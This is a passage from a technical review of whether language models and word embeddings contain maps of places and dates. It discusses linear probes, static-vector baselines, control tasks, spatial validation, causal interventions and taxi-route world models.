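| Disasters and accidents | 0.61 | 34% |
| Crime and law | 0.37 | 23% |
| Politics | 0.32 | 20% |
| Sport | 0.08 | 5% |
| Human interest | 0.03 | 2% |

A model trained on sports pages would therefore have much less geographic information to learn from than one trained on disaster reports. These figures may understate the effect of distance in other text because Hu and colleagues left out pairs of cities that never appeared together and used a British newspaper, which probably covers American cities mostly in national stories. They also counted mentions anywhere in the same article, whereas Karkada and colleagues counted only pairs of words at most 16 words apart.

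If a city's fame multiplies its joint mentions with every other city by the same factor, dividing by $P_iP_j$ cancels the effect, but special ties between particular cities remain. For example, New York and Los Angeles share entertainment news, and Hu and colleagues cite work showing that places at the same administrative level appear together more often. Borders can also matter more than distance, as they did for the Iranian cities in Louwerse and colleagues' Arabic map.

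Uneven spacing distorts the map even if the symmetry is perfect. The leading eigenvectors capture as much variance as possible over all the names, so a region with many names influences them more than an equally large region with few. If a list had hundreds of European towns and a dozen Australian ones, the leading eigenvectors would mostly describe Europe. In their study of the night sky, Storan and colleagues correct for this by giving less weight to objects in dense regions.

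That study also shows how much the choice of text matters. In the general Wikipedia sample, how often two stars or constellations occur together is almost unrelated to how close they are in the sky (correlation 0.01), because most of the names have other meanings. In four observing guides totaling only 131,000 words, the correlations range from 0.22 to 0.45. Embeddings built from the guides put 39 objects in roughly the right places, with an average cosine of 0.55 between recovered and true positions, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects. However, Storan and colleagues chose these four guides from 24 astronomy books because they showed the correlation. About one book in 24 would pass their 5% test by chance, so the selection probably makes the match look somewhat better than it is.

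### What remains unexplained in transformers

The proofs apply to word embeddings, which learn only from pairs of words. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, also uses word order and context. Karkada and colleagues report a result from Gemma 2 2B that their theory can't explain. When they gave the model only the word "May", the word's vector was out of position relative to the other months in every layer. When they used the prompt "The month of the year is May", this distortion faded over successive layers.

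Context may also explain how language models learn a map of the sky even though general text hardly contains one. Storan and colleagues reanalysed the hidden states that Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, produced for 188 stars and constellations when prompted about closeness in the sky. The leading components matched the theory's waves on a sphere in the predicted order, as they did in five of the seven models examined. But average similarity at each angular distance accounted for only 49% of the variation between pairs, so much of the structure depends on something other than position.

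Finding waves in a transformer doesn't prove that co-occurrence produced them. The mathematics requires only that similarity fall smoothly with distance, so a model that learned dates in some other way could have the same components. A direct test would be to train one transformer on ordinary text and another on text with altered co-occurrences, then compare their maps. Karkada and colleagues altered co-occurrence statistics only for word embeddings. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) offers a possible link between co-occurrence and transformers. It reports that the average pattern of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer passes information between tokens, correlates strongly with co-occurrence.

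The theory also doesn't explain why GPT-2 places recent years further apart than early ones. With exact symmetry, the distance between two year vectors depends only on the gap between the years, so 1990 and 1991 should be as far apart as 1910 and 1911. Dropping the weaker components changes the spacing, but equally at both ends of the timeline. The uneven spacing must therefore come from asymmetric co-occurrence statistics in the text or from the transformer. Fitting the exponential curve separately to early and recent years would help to tell which, since a faster fall in co-occurrence for recent years would suggest the text is the cause.

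The origin of the circle also doesn't explain how a model calculates with months. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) finds that Llama converts the month to a number, adds in base 10 and converts the sum back into a month. It does this even though a circle would be convenient for such calculations. For example, a model could find the month five months after November by rotating 150 degrees.

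## How much of the map simple word vectors already contain

If word co-occurrence alone can produce a map, static word embeddings should already contain much of what Gurnee and Tegmark found in Llama-2. Barenholtz tested this by fitting the same kind of linear probe to static embeddings for the same 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures, with the same train-test split.

### Word averages and Wikipedia articles

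The simplest baseline averages the vectors of the words in each name. These are the held-out R² values, next to the published ones for Llama-2:

| Vectors | Coordinates | Year of death |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GloVe | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Word2Vec | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| fastText | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.91 | 0.83 |

On places, the averaged word vectors reach 56% to 67% of Llama-2-7B's R², with 300 numbers per name instead of 4,096. But Garg's regressions, which used only the spelling of the names, scored 0.61 on places and 0.60 on figures, higher than all three averages. Much of the averages' score may therefore come from the language and form of a name, and less from what people write about the place.

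Wikipedia2Vec provides a baseline that doesn't depend on spelling. It learns a vector for each Wikipedia article as well as for each word. London, Ontario, has its own article and so its own vector, which reflects the words around links to that article. For places with such a vector, R² is 0.79 for both latitude and longitude, which is level with Pythia-2.8B but below Llama-2-7B. For year of death, the article vectors match Llama-2-7B.

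### Which items each score covers

Llama-2-7B gets 0.88 for coordinates in one comparison and about 0.90 in the other, mainly because the two comparisons use different items. About 85% of the place names contain at least one word with a GloVe vector, which leaves about 33,500 places. Wikipedia2Vec has an article vector for 89% of places but only 63% of historical figures. Barenholtz compared the article vectors with the other vectors only on items that have an article vector, and these items are easier for every model. The table shows R² for probes trained on all the items.

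| Vectors | Places with article vector (lat. / long.) | Places without | Figures with article vector | Figures without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GloVe | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.34 / 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| fastText | 0.59 / 0.62 | 0.43 / 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.59 / 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.70 / 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

For the historical figures, part of the drop occurs because R² measures error relative to the spread of death years, and those without an article vector died within a narrower range (a standard deviation of 396 years instead of 482). With the same errors, Llama-2-7B's score would fall from 0.82 to 0.73. Only the remaining drop, from 0.73 to 0.68, reflects larger errors.

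The scores, averaged over latitude and longitude, range from 0.74 to 0.79 across the item sets for Pythia-2.8B and from 0.87 to 0.90 for Llama-2-7B. Llama scores higher on every set, so the choice of items doesn't explain its lead.

### A predictor that knows only the country

Gurnee and Tegmark had warned that a probe could place every item at the centre of its country. Barenholtz measured how well this would score. A predictor that receives only a place's country, and answers with that country's average position, reaches an R² of 0.96:

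$$R^2_{\text{country}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y}_{c(i)})^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $\bar{y}_{c(i)}$ is the average for the country of place $i$. Only 4% of the variance in coordinates lies within countries. No language model in these experiments scores as high as 0.96, so none of their R² values on the world dataset requires any knowledge of where places lie within a country.

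Within-country correlation tests this directly. Subtract each country's average from both the true and the predicted coordinates of its places, then correlate what remains. This invented example has six cities in two countries:

| City | True latitude | Predicted latitude | True minus country mean | Predicted minus country mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tromsø | 70 | 63 | 6 | −1 |
| Trondheim | 63 | 64 | −1 | 0 |
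| Stavanger | 59 | 65 | −5 | 1 |
| Florence | 44 | 40 | 3 | −1 |
| Naples | 41 | 41 | 0 | 0 |
| Palermo | 38 | 42 | −3 | 1 |

R² is 0.86, which looks excellent, but the predictions have both Norway and Italy upside down. The within-country correlation is −0.95.

On the real data, the within-country correlations for latitude and longitude are 0.35 and 0.23 for Llama-2-7B, 0.20 and 0.12 for Pythia-2.8B, and near 0.06 for GloVe. Barenholtz concludes that the language models do better than static vectors mostly because they put places in the right country, and that all the models order places poorly within a country.

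For historical figures, the same control uses the century of death, which accounts for 99.6% of the variance. Llama-2-7B's within-century correlation is only 0.12, but this test is much harder than the one for countries. Passing it requires dates accurate to within a few decades in a dataset that spans almost 3,000 years, and Llama-2-7B's median error is about 100 years. A coarser split is more informative. Knowing only whether a figure died before 500, between 500 and 1400, or later gives an R² of 0.80, about the same as Llama-2-7B's and much higher than GloVe's 0.50.

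### Hidden states with the country removed

Another of Barenholtz's experiments shows that the within-country correlations understate what Llama-2-7B's hidden states contain. In it, Barenholtz subtracts the average hidden state for each country from the hidden states of places in that country, then fits a new probe to what is left.

| Llama-2-7B hidden states | R² (lat. / long.) | Within-country correlation (lat. / long.) |
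| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.35 / 0.23 |
| Country removed | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.55 / 0.53 |
| Country and static vectors removed | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.46 / 0.39 |
| Country and random directions removed | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.54 / 0.52 |

Removing the country reduces R² to almost nothing but improves the order within countries. These results are compatible because variance within countries is only 4% of the total, and a correlation of 0.55 explains at most 30% of that, or about 1% of the total. The first probe probably did worse within countries because getting the country right reduced its squared error far more, even if the directions it used added noise to the order within each country. Pythia-2.8B's within-country correlations also rose, from 0.20 and 0.12 to 0.47 and 0.49.

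The last two rows test whether the order within countries comes from the same word associations that static vectors capture. Barenholtz removed everything in the remaining hidden states that a linear map from the static vectors could predict and, in a separate run for comparison, removed random directions with the same total variance. Removing the static part lowered the latitude correlation by about 0.07 more than removing random directions did, and the longitude correlation by about 0.12 more. The drops are statistically reliable, but most of the order within countries remains. Almost none remains within centuries for historical figures, where the correlation falls from 0.13 to 0.03.

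So Llama-2-7B encodes the order of places within countries moderately well, and most of that order can't be recovered linearly from static vectors. The control doesn't rule out that the order could come from features for states and provinces, like those Modell found for the United States. Subtracting each state's average as well as each country's would test that.

### Missing continents and missing periods

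Gurnee and Tegmark's held-out countries usually had neighbours in the training data. Barenholtz made the test harder by leaving out whole continents. These are the median errors in degrees of latitude and longitude:

| Continent left out | GloVe | Llama-2-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Africa | 24.7 / 32.9 | 19.5 / 16.9 |
| Americas | 19.1 / 141.9 | 26.6 / 152.5 |
| Asia | 12.0 / 76.9 | 6.5 / 70.3 |
| Europe | 37.8 / 38.7 | 34.4 / 23.6 |
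| Oceania | 61.2 / 168.2 | 54.4 / 147.8 |
| None (random split) | 12 / 34 | 3 / 8 |

Over all five continents together, R² is −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude with Llama-2-7B, compared with −0.52 and −0.89 with GloVe, so both models' predictions are worse than always guessing the average position.

A linear probe would make the longitude errors even if the hidden states contained a perfect globe, so the errors are weaker evidence against a map than they appear. Suppose the hidden state of a place on the equator at longitude $\lambda$ contained $x = \cos\lambda$ and $y = \sin\lambda$, and the training places were spread evenly from 0° to 180° east. The best linear prediction of longitude would be about $90 - 73\cos\lambda$ degrees, which is never more than 17 degrees off in that half of the world. For a place at 90° west, the cosine is 0 and the prediction is 90° east, on the opposite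 side of the Earth. A fair test would predict the coordinates $x$, $y$ and $z$ instead of longitude, as Drori did.

That explanation doesn't work for latitude, which depends on $z$ alone. The other continents have plenty of places as far north as most of Europe and as far south as most of Australia, yet with Llama-2-7B the median latitude error is still 34 degrees for Europe and 54 for Oceania. Perhaps the probe relies on features that correlate with latitude on the training continents but not on the held-out one. For example, people may write about Australia and New Zealand in similar ways to Britain and North America. A probe trained on four continents doesn't find a north-south direction that all continents share, though one may still exist.

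Dates transfer better. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five periods with equal numbers of people and left out each in turn. Over all periods, R² was 0.19 for Llama-2-7B and −0.11 for GloVe. The most informative period is 1600 to 1814, where the median error was 97 years for Llama-2-7B, 133 for Pythia-2.8B and 183 for GloVe, while guessing 1400 for everyone would be off by about 300 years. Llama-2-7B's error of 108 years for 1386 to 1599 is weak evidence of transfer, because guessing 1400 would do slightly better if deaths were spread evenly over the period. Llama-2-7B's errors were 509 and 337 years for the earliest and latest periods, which require extrapolation.

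### Removing the directions for country names

Static vectors must get their geography from somewhere, and country names are an obvious candidate. Barenholtz tested this by deleting the directions that such words span. If the columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span most of the variation among the vectors for "France", "Japan" and so on, the edited vector of a place is

$$x' = x - VV^\top x$$

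The experiment then fits a new probe to the edited vectors.

The paper's first version, from March 2026, used fewer than 300 cities. Removing 20 directions for country names worsened the predictions far more than removing random directions. For longitude, country names were the only group of words whose removal had much effect. Removing six groups of words together, including climate, region and culture, took out 105 of 300 dimensions and cut the R² for latitude from 0.71 to 0.27. Removing 105 random dimensions lowered it by 0.05. According to the first version, a substantial part of the map depends on identifiable vocabulary.

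The revised version repeated the test on 33,500 places and found a much weaker effect. Without the country-name directions, R² fell by 0.095 from 0.47 for latitude and by 0.091 from 0.53 for longitude. Country names still mattered more than anything else, but compass words such as "north" mattered no more than random words.

Both differences in method affect the result in the same direction. With tens of thousands of training places, a new probe can find the same information in other directions, which is hard to do with a few hundred cities. The revised version also compared each group with 200 sets of random words of similar frequency. Removing these random sets lowered the score more than one might expect (by 0.055 for longitude), so part of the damage comes from deleting word directions of any kind. The larger test is better evidence, and it suggests that geographic information is spread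 widely through the vectors.

### GDP and population

The first version also reported that probes could not recover a city's elevation, GDP per capita or population from static vectors. It presented this as a sign that probes recover only properties that shape how people write.

Earlier work points the other way. Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, predicted facts about 260 countries and 1,645 cities from Word2Vec vectors with 1,000 dimensions. Their score is the median gap between an item's predicted and true rank, as a share of the whole list, so 0 is perfect. These are some of the results for countries outside the training data:

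| Attribute | Word2Vec | Always guessing the mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latitude and longitude | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| GDP per capita | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Telephone calling code | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Total GDP | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Population | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Numeric ISO country code | 0.26 | 0.23 |

GDP per capita did almost as well as location. Gupta and colleagues suggest that people write differently about rich and poor countries, while total GDP depends largely on a country's size and affects what people write less. The ISO codes, which follow roughly alphabetical order, are a good control because ordinary text should not reveal them. Calling codes follow world regions, so a model can predict them from a country's region. Region may also explain some of the success with GDP per capita.

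The two studies don't directly contradict each other, since one looked at cities and the other at countries, but the failure in the first version is only weak evidence that the information is missing. Its probes had to learn 300 weights per property from fewer than 300 cities. Small test sets also give very noisy results. With 20 test cities, a measured correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Barenholtz notes in the revised version that all its probes include a constant term, so the earlier ones may have lacked one. Leaving it out would do the most harm when predicting quantities whose average is far from zero, such as population. Louwerse and Zwaan had also found that larger cities appear more often in newspapers, so text probably contains some trace of population. Barenholtz acknowledged in the first version that a low R² doesn't prove the information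 is missing, and removed the analysis of this small set of cities from the revision.

### What the language models add

The language models' clearest advantage is precision. With a random split, Llama-2-7B's median errors are 3 degrees of latitude and 8 of longitude, about a quarter of GloVe's. The article vectors match Pythia-2.8B on R², but their median error in kilometres is about twice as large.

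The article vectors also have an advantage over the language models because someone has already matched each name to the right Wikipedia article, while Llama-2 gets only the name and must infer which place it means. By default, Wikipedia2Vec also learns from the links between articles, which contain more than word associations. But these vectors come from a single 2018 copy of Wikipedia, far less text than Llama-2 was trained on, so a static model trained on more text might close more of the gap.

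Joining the static vectors to Llama-2-7B's hidden states didn't improve the probe. The hidden states already contain whatever the static vectors contribute to the map, in a form that can be recovered with a linear probe. Barenholtz tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters, so the comparisons within countries and across continents could give different results for current models.

Barenholtz ran the same control on recent claims that language models represent pain and emotions. Averaged static vectors ranked a sentence about pain above a matched control sentence 85% to 88% of the time. They scored 84% to 88% at telling twelve emotions apart in stories written without naming them.

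### Control tasks

Static vectors show what simpler data can provide, but a probe can also learn the answer by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to label words by part of speech, using hidden states from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The hidden states can't contain these labels, so a probe can get them right only by memorising them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

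| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural network is no better than the linear probe on real labels but much better at memorising, so its accuracy is weaker evidence of what ELMo encodes. Hewitt and Liang found that using fewer hidden units raised selectivity with little loss of accuracy, while dropout, the most popular way to limit such probes, did not reliably raise it.

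*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random control task is too unlike language. In real text, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. The best model for the control task therefore just memorises each word's label, which makes the control task a poor comparison for a task that depends on context.

Memorising labels helps a probe only when the test words also appeared in training, and in map tests the held-out cities did not. Any probe will therefore fail to predict random coordinates for new cities, however much it can memorise. The shuffled coordinates that Liétard and colleagues used give the score expected by chance, but they don't show whether a probe memorised the position of each country.

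Shuffling labels by group fixes this. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used this method on hidden states from different points in a model's written reasoning. The probes predicted whether a hidden state would help the model answer correctly. States from earlier points helped more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gave all states at the same position a single random label. The other shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the second control, so they had picked up more than position.

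For places, the first control would move each country to a random spot on the globe while keeping its cities in the same positions relative to each other. If Llama-2 had only a separate feature for each country, a probe should learn this false map as easily as the real one. If the probe learned the real map more easily, that would be evidence that the hidden states of neighbouring countries are already arranged geographically. Equal scores would be hard to interpret, because 4,096 dimensions are enough to separate a few hundred countries however they are arranged. Restricting the probe to a few principal components would make the comparison more informative. The second control would shuffle coordinates among the places within each country to give a chance level for the within-country correlation.

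### Testing in blocks

Choosing test items at random also makes a map look more accurate than it is, because nearby places resemble each other. In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) predicted the amount of wood in central African forests from satellite and climate data. R² was 0.53 with random test sites. It fell to 0.14 when they held out whole clusters of sites, and was close to zero for sites more than 100 km from any training site. A model given only the coordinates did about as well as the one with satellite data, so the original model had mostly learned which training sites were nearby.

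Held-out blocks need a gap around them if test places would otherwise lie just across the border from training places. *CartoVec* holds out whole tiles of the map but leaves no gap between training and test tiles. *Recoverable Geographic Location Information in Earth-Observation Embeddings* adds one. It predicts the locations of 284 European solar farms from embeddings of satellite images, grouping farms within 25 km of each other and then excluding training farms within increasing distances of the test farms, up to 100 km. Errors generally grew as the exclusion distance increased. For text embeddings, a fixed gap in kilometres may not be enough, because places in the same country share language and vocabulary over much longer distances.

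The same study shuffled locations by block. It moved each block of farms to another block's position, kept the arrangement inside the block, and repeated the whole analysis 999 times. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles that score at least as well as the real data}}{999 + 1}$$

No shuffle matched the real data, so $p$ was 0.001, the lowest possible value. This shows that the embeddings contain some geographic information, but the p-value doesn't measure how precise the map is.

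Confidence intervals also need to account for correlated errors within countries. Suppose a dataset has 100 places in each of 200 countries, and the errors of two places in the same country correlate at 0.3. The 20,000 places then carry only as much information about the average error as 20,000/(1 + 99 × 0.3), or about 650, independent places, so an interval that treats them all as independent is 5.5 times too narrow. Block resampling avoids this by repeatedly drawing whole countries at random, with replacement, and recalculating the score each time. Barenholtz did this 1,000 times with 273 countries to get intervals for the effect of removing the static vectors.

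Resampling can't make up for places that are missing from the data. Of the 284 solar farms, 231 were in Spain. The best embeddings had a mean error of 180 km, but giving each country equal weight raised it to 333 km, with a 95% interval from 201 to 486 km. When the researchers left out Romania's two farms, every combination of embedding and predictor misplaced them by at least 884 km on average.

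## What a recovered map shows about a model's understanding

Someone who recovers a map from a model's vectors could be making any of five claims about the model, and each needs its own test.

1. The vectors contain the information. Some reader, however complex, must locate held-out places better than it does after training on shuffled coordinates.
2. A simple reader can find it. The reader must be a linear probe, a seed axis or a method without labels.
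3. It goes beyond word association. The vectors must beat static word embeddings on the same items.
4. The model uses it. Changing the structure inside the model must change the model's answers in the way the map predicts.
5. It forms a coherent map. Answers to different questions about the same places must agree with each other, even where the training text contains no answer.

Each claim can be true even if the one after it is false. A vector that preserves the spelling of a city's name contains the city's location, because anyone with an atlas can look up the name, but Garg's linear regressions recovered the location only partly from spelling. Linear probes find a rough map in GloVe vectors, although GloVe learns only from word associations. Llama-2-7B's hidden states order places within countries better than static vectors can explain, but Barenholtz didn't test whether the model's answers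 depend on that order. A model trained on taxi routes can use the direction of the destination while encoding few of the streets.

### The dispute over "world models"

Gary Marcus, a psychologist who often criticises large language models, objected to Gurnee and Tegmark's claim that such models learn "literal world models". He largely accepted their results but argued that "correlations aren't causal, semantic models". In his view, text about cities can reflect their locations without giving a model anything it could reason with. He also cited studies from 2009 and 2017 that had found similar maps with much simpler methods. Barenholtz's later comparison supports much of this, except for the order of places within countries.

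Marcus also noted that the published map puts dozens of cities in the Atlantic, which no person would believe. The probe may cause some of these errors. When a regression explains a share R² of the variance, its predictions lie on average only that fraction of the way from the mean to the true value. Suppose R² is 0.91 and the training places average 0° longitude. Predictions for places at 74° west, such as New York, would then average about 67° west. At New York's latitude, that is some 560 km too far east, well out to sea. This pull toward the mean can't explain cities placed thousands of kilometres from the coast.

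The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Marcus consulted, objected that the map treats longitude as a line from −180 to 180 that never wraps around. But Gurnee and Tegmark chose that scale for their probe. The probe in *There is a globe in your LLM* used positions on a globe and also worked, so the flat scale isn't evidence about the model.

Davis's other suggestion, which is harder to answer, is to ask the model how far a city that the map misplaces is from one that it places correctly, and see whether the answer contains the same error. Davis would bet "very long odds" that it doesn't. Researchers could test this by computing each distance from both the true coordinates and the probe's, then checking which predicts the model's answers better. They would need pairs of cities whose distances are unlikely to appear in the model's training data.

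If the model's answers about distances repeated the map's errors, that would be strong evidence that the model uses the map. Correct answers where the map is wrong would be ambiguous, because the probe alone could have caused the map's error. Gurnee and Tegmark experimented on single neurons but never asked the model for a distance, so their results don't settle the matter. Chen and colleagues trained probes to reproduce distances as well as coordinates and took their success as a sign of a "true spatial world model", but this tests only what a probe can extract.

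Part of the disagreement is about the word "model". Gurnee and Tegmark write that their representations "do not constitute a dynamic causal world model in their own right". *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) offers a testable definition. Its example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network turns camera images into motor commands. The network uses a world model if its computation splits into two steps, one from the image to a position on a simplified floor plan and another from that position to the command. The definition also excludes world models that follow trivially from the data or the task. A successful probe is evidence for the first step only.

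Philosophers have a similar reason for asking whether a model uses the map. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that a match in structure can't be enough to make something a representation, because such matches are everywhere. For example, international calling codes follow world regions, but that doesn't mean a list of them understands geography.

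### Moving a day around its circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) tested directly whether language models use their representations of days and months in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They asked three models questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?", covering every day of the week and every duration from one to seven days. They did the same for months, with durations from one to twelve.

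| Model | Days correct, of 49 | Months correct, of 144 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Random guessing | 7 | 12 |

Days and months also form circles in GPT-2's vectors, but when GPT-2 is asked to calculate with days or months, its answers are no better than guesses. A clear circle therefore doesn't show that a model can use it to calculate.

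For the other two models, Engels and colleagues changed the position on the circle and watched the answer. They reduced the hidden states at the day's token to five principal components, $W$, and trained a linear probe $P$ to map these to the day's point on a circle of radius one. To replace Monday with Thursday, they built a new hidden state

$$x^* = \bar{x} + W^\top P^+\bigl(\text{circle}(\text{Thursday}) - PW\bar{x}\bigr)$$

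where $\bar{x}$ is the average hidden state over all the questions and $P^+$ reverses the probe as far as possible. The probe reads the result as exactly Thursday. Everything outside the plane of the circle is set to the average, so the model can't fall back on another copy of "Monday". If the model uses the circle, "two days from Monday" should now produce "Saturday".

Engels and colleagues measured how far the edit shifted each model's preference from the old answer to the new one. In early layers, changing the circle had almost the same effect as replacing the whole hidden state with one from a question about the other day, and usually a larger effect than replacing all five components. The effect faded after about layer 15, where the models copy the day to the end of the question.

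They also checked that the circle wasn't a product of their labelled probe. They had found a plane for the days of the week in Mistral 7B by grouping the directions of a sparse autoencoder, a method that doesn't use the order of the days. In layer 8, edits in that plane worked nearly as well as edits with the ordinary probe. When they applied both to layer 6 without refitting, the edits in the autoencoder's plane still worked, but the edits with the probe had no effect.

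This is good evidence that the calculation gets the day from the circle, but not that the model adds days by rotating around it. Rotation should work equally well at any point on the circle, but *Arithmetic in the Wild* reports that Llama-3.1-8B answers every month question correctly when the sum stays within the year and only 55% when it passes December. That gap may depend on the questions, since Llama 3 8B made only one mistake on the 144 month questions that Engels and colleagues asked, 78 of which pass December.

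Wurgaft and colleagues, who had moved hidden states along a curve of days, also ran the experiment in reverse. They searched for edits that would make the model's answers change from one day to the next as they naturally do, and the edits they found followed the curve's bends. The link between the curve and the answers therefore holds in both directions.

All of these experiments used short questions of a fixed form, so their evidence of use may not carry over to other settings, such as longer texts. In one test in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), pushing the hidden states in the same direction had opposite effects on the answers depending on whether the question came alone or after a long conversation. In another test, the effects went the same way in both cases.

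### Interventions on places

Similar experiments on places are rarer, and most test something simpler than a map. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) used descriptions of where objects stand relative to each other. It added the direction for a relation such as "above" to the last hidden state before the answer and asked the model where the object was. For "above", the answer followed the added direction in all 100 cases. But an edit this close to the answer could work by making the word "above" more likely.

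*Geometric Representations of African Languages* (2026) works with countries. For each country $c$, it takes the average hidden state $\mu_c$ of sentences about that country, subtracts the average $\mu_W$ of Western sentences, and adds the scaled difference while the model writes:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\frac{\mu_c - \mu_W}{\|\mu_c - \mu_W\|}$$

A second model then judges which country the text is about. This measures whether a direction can evoke a country. The score could be perfect even if the first model had a separate feature for each country and no information about which countries are neighbours.

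Researchers could test for a map by changing a city's position without changing its country. For example, they could edit the hidden state for Lyon so that a probe places it about 570 km further north, next to Brussels. If the model uses the map, it should then give a shorter distance to Amsterdam and a longer one to Marseille, but still answer that people in Lyon speak French. If the edit instead made Lyon more Belgian in general, the model's answers about language and food would change too.

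### Taxi routes through Manhattan

The most detailed evidence on whether a model has a coherent map, and uses it, comes from models that never saw ordinary text. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes through Manhattan. Each route gives a starting point and a destination, followed by directions such as "north" or "southwest". The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained separate models on shortest paths, on shortest paths with randomly altered street lengths, and on random walks.

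A common way to test such a model is to check whether its next move is legal. Vafa and colleagues use a variant of Connect Four to show how weak this test is. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a model that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, though it has no information about the board.

Two further scores therefore use longer continuations. Two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination should allow the same turns from then on, and the compression score measures how often the model accepts the same continuations after both. When two routes end in different places, some continuations are legal after only one of them. The distinction score is the share of these continuations that the model accepts after that route and rejects after the other.

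| Training routes | Legal next turn | Intersection found by linear probe | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest paths | about 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | about 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The new scores show that two of the three models had not learned the map of Manhattan, and that the third failed half of the compression tests. All three had passed the usual tests, including a linear probe.

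Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that the random-walk model's routes imply. They generated routes for 6,400 pairs of intersections and added a street wherever a route required one that doesn't exist. The resulting map contains streets labelled northwest that run east, and streets that would have to pass over others. To check whether a few random errors could cause this, they inserted such errors into correct routes at the model's error rate. The map from those routes was much closer to the real one.

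The failures matter when a driver has to leave the planned route. The shortest-path model produced valid routes 99% of the time, but this fell to 69% when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, and to 8% when they replaced 10%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 74% of the time when they replaced three quarters of its turns.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a much better map inside the random-walk model than its routes suggest. They computed a direction for each intersection by averaging the hidden states there. For 99.6% of intersections, they could use these directions to identify the current intersection at least 90% of the time. They also trained a probe for each turn, and these probes correctly predicted the next intersection for 89% of legal turns at intersections left out of the probes' training.

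Beckmann and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the map, with an edit they call teleportation. The taxi is at intersection $X$, one turn from its destination. The destination is also one turn from another intersection, $T$, but the turn is different. They subtracted the direction representing $X$ from the model's hidden state and added the one representing $T$. In 93% of 200 cases, the model then chose the turn that leads from $T$ to the destination. It never did so without the edit, and did so in 8% of cases when the edit used random intersections.

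The model also has a "goal compass", a circle in its hidden states that encodes the direction of the destination. Setting the compass to a fixed direction made the taxi head that way. Removing the compass left the turns legal but made distant destinations very hard to reach.

Beckmann and colleagues argue that the model has a good map, and that the impossible streets appear because it loses track of its location. More than 4,500 intersection directions share a small part of the hidden state, with 90% of their variance in 244 dimensions. Late in a long route, the signal for the true intersection can become weaker than the signal for another one, and the model makes a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. The reconstruction made this more likely, because its destinations were typically 32 moves from the starting point, compared with nine in training. Strengthening the signal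 for the correct intersection raised the share of routes without illegal turns from 91.5% to 97.3%.

Their result also makes the compression score weaker evidence about maps. In all 146 pairs of routes they examined, the model's hidden states correctly encoded that both routes ended at the same intersection, even in the 94 pairs that failed the test. Moving the destination further away lowered compression from 0.98 to 0.17 but barely changed how well the hidden states encoded the shared intersection. However, strengthening the position signal raised compression only from 0.52 to 0.69, so much of the failure remains.

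Vafa and colleagues' conclusion still holds for the other two models. In the shortest-path model, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of intersections, and the probe for the next intersection was right 24% of the time. Yet changing that model's goal compass still steered the taxi, so the model uses a spatial structure without having a coherent map.

The random-walk model could fail a recovery test based on geographic distances even though it has a street map and uses it. Its directions for intersections are arranged mainly by which turns are legal and only weakly by location, so a map drawn from them without labels would probably put distant intersections with the same legal turns side by side. A linear probe does predict the latitude and longitude of held-out intersections from these directions, with an R² of 0.988, but Beckmann and colleagues did not show that the model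 uses these coordinates.

Changing the training objective can help. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained models on the same kind of taxi data to predict both the next turn and their own next hidden state. These models reached a compression score of 0.71.

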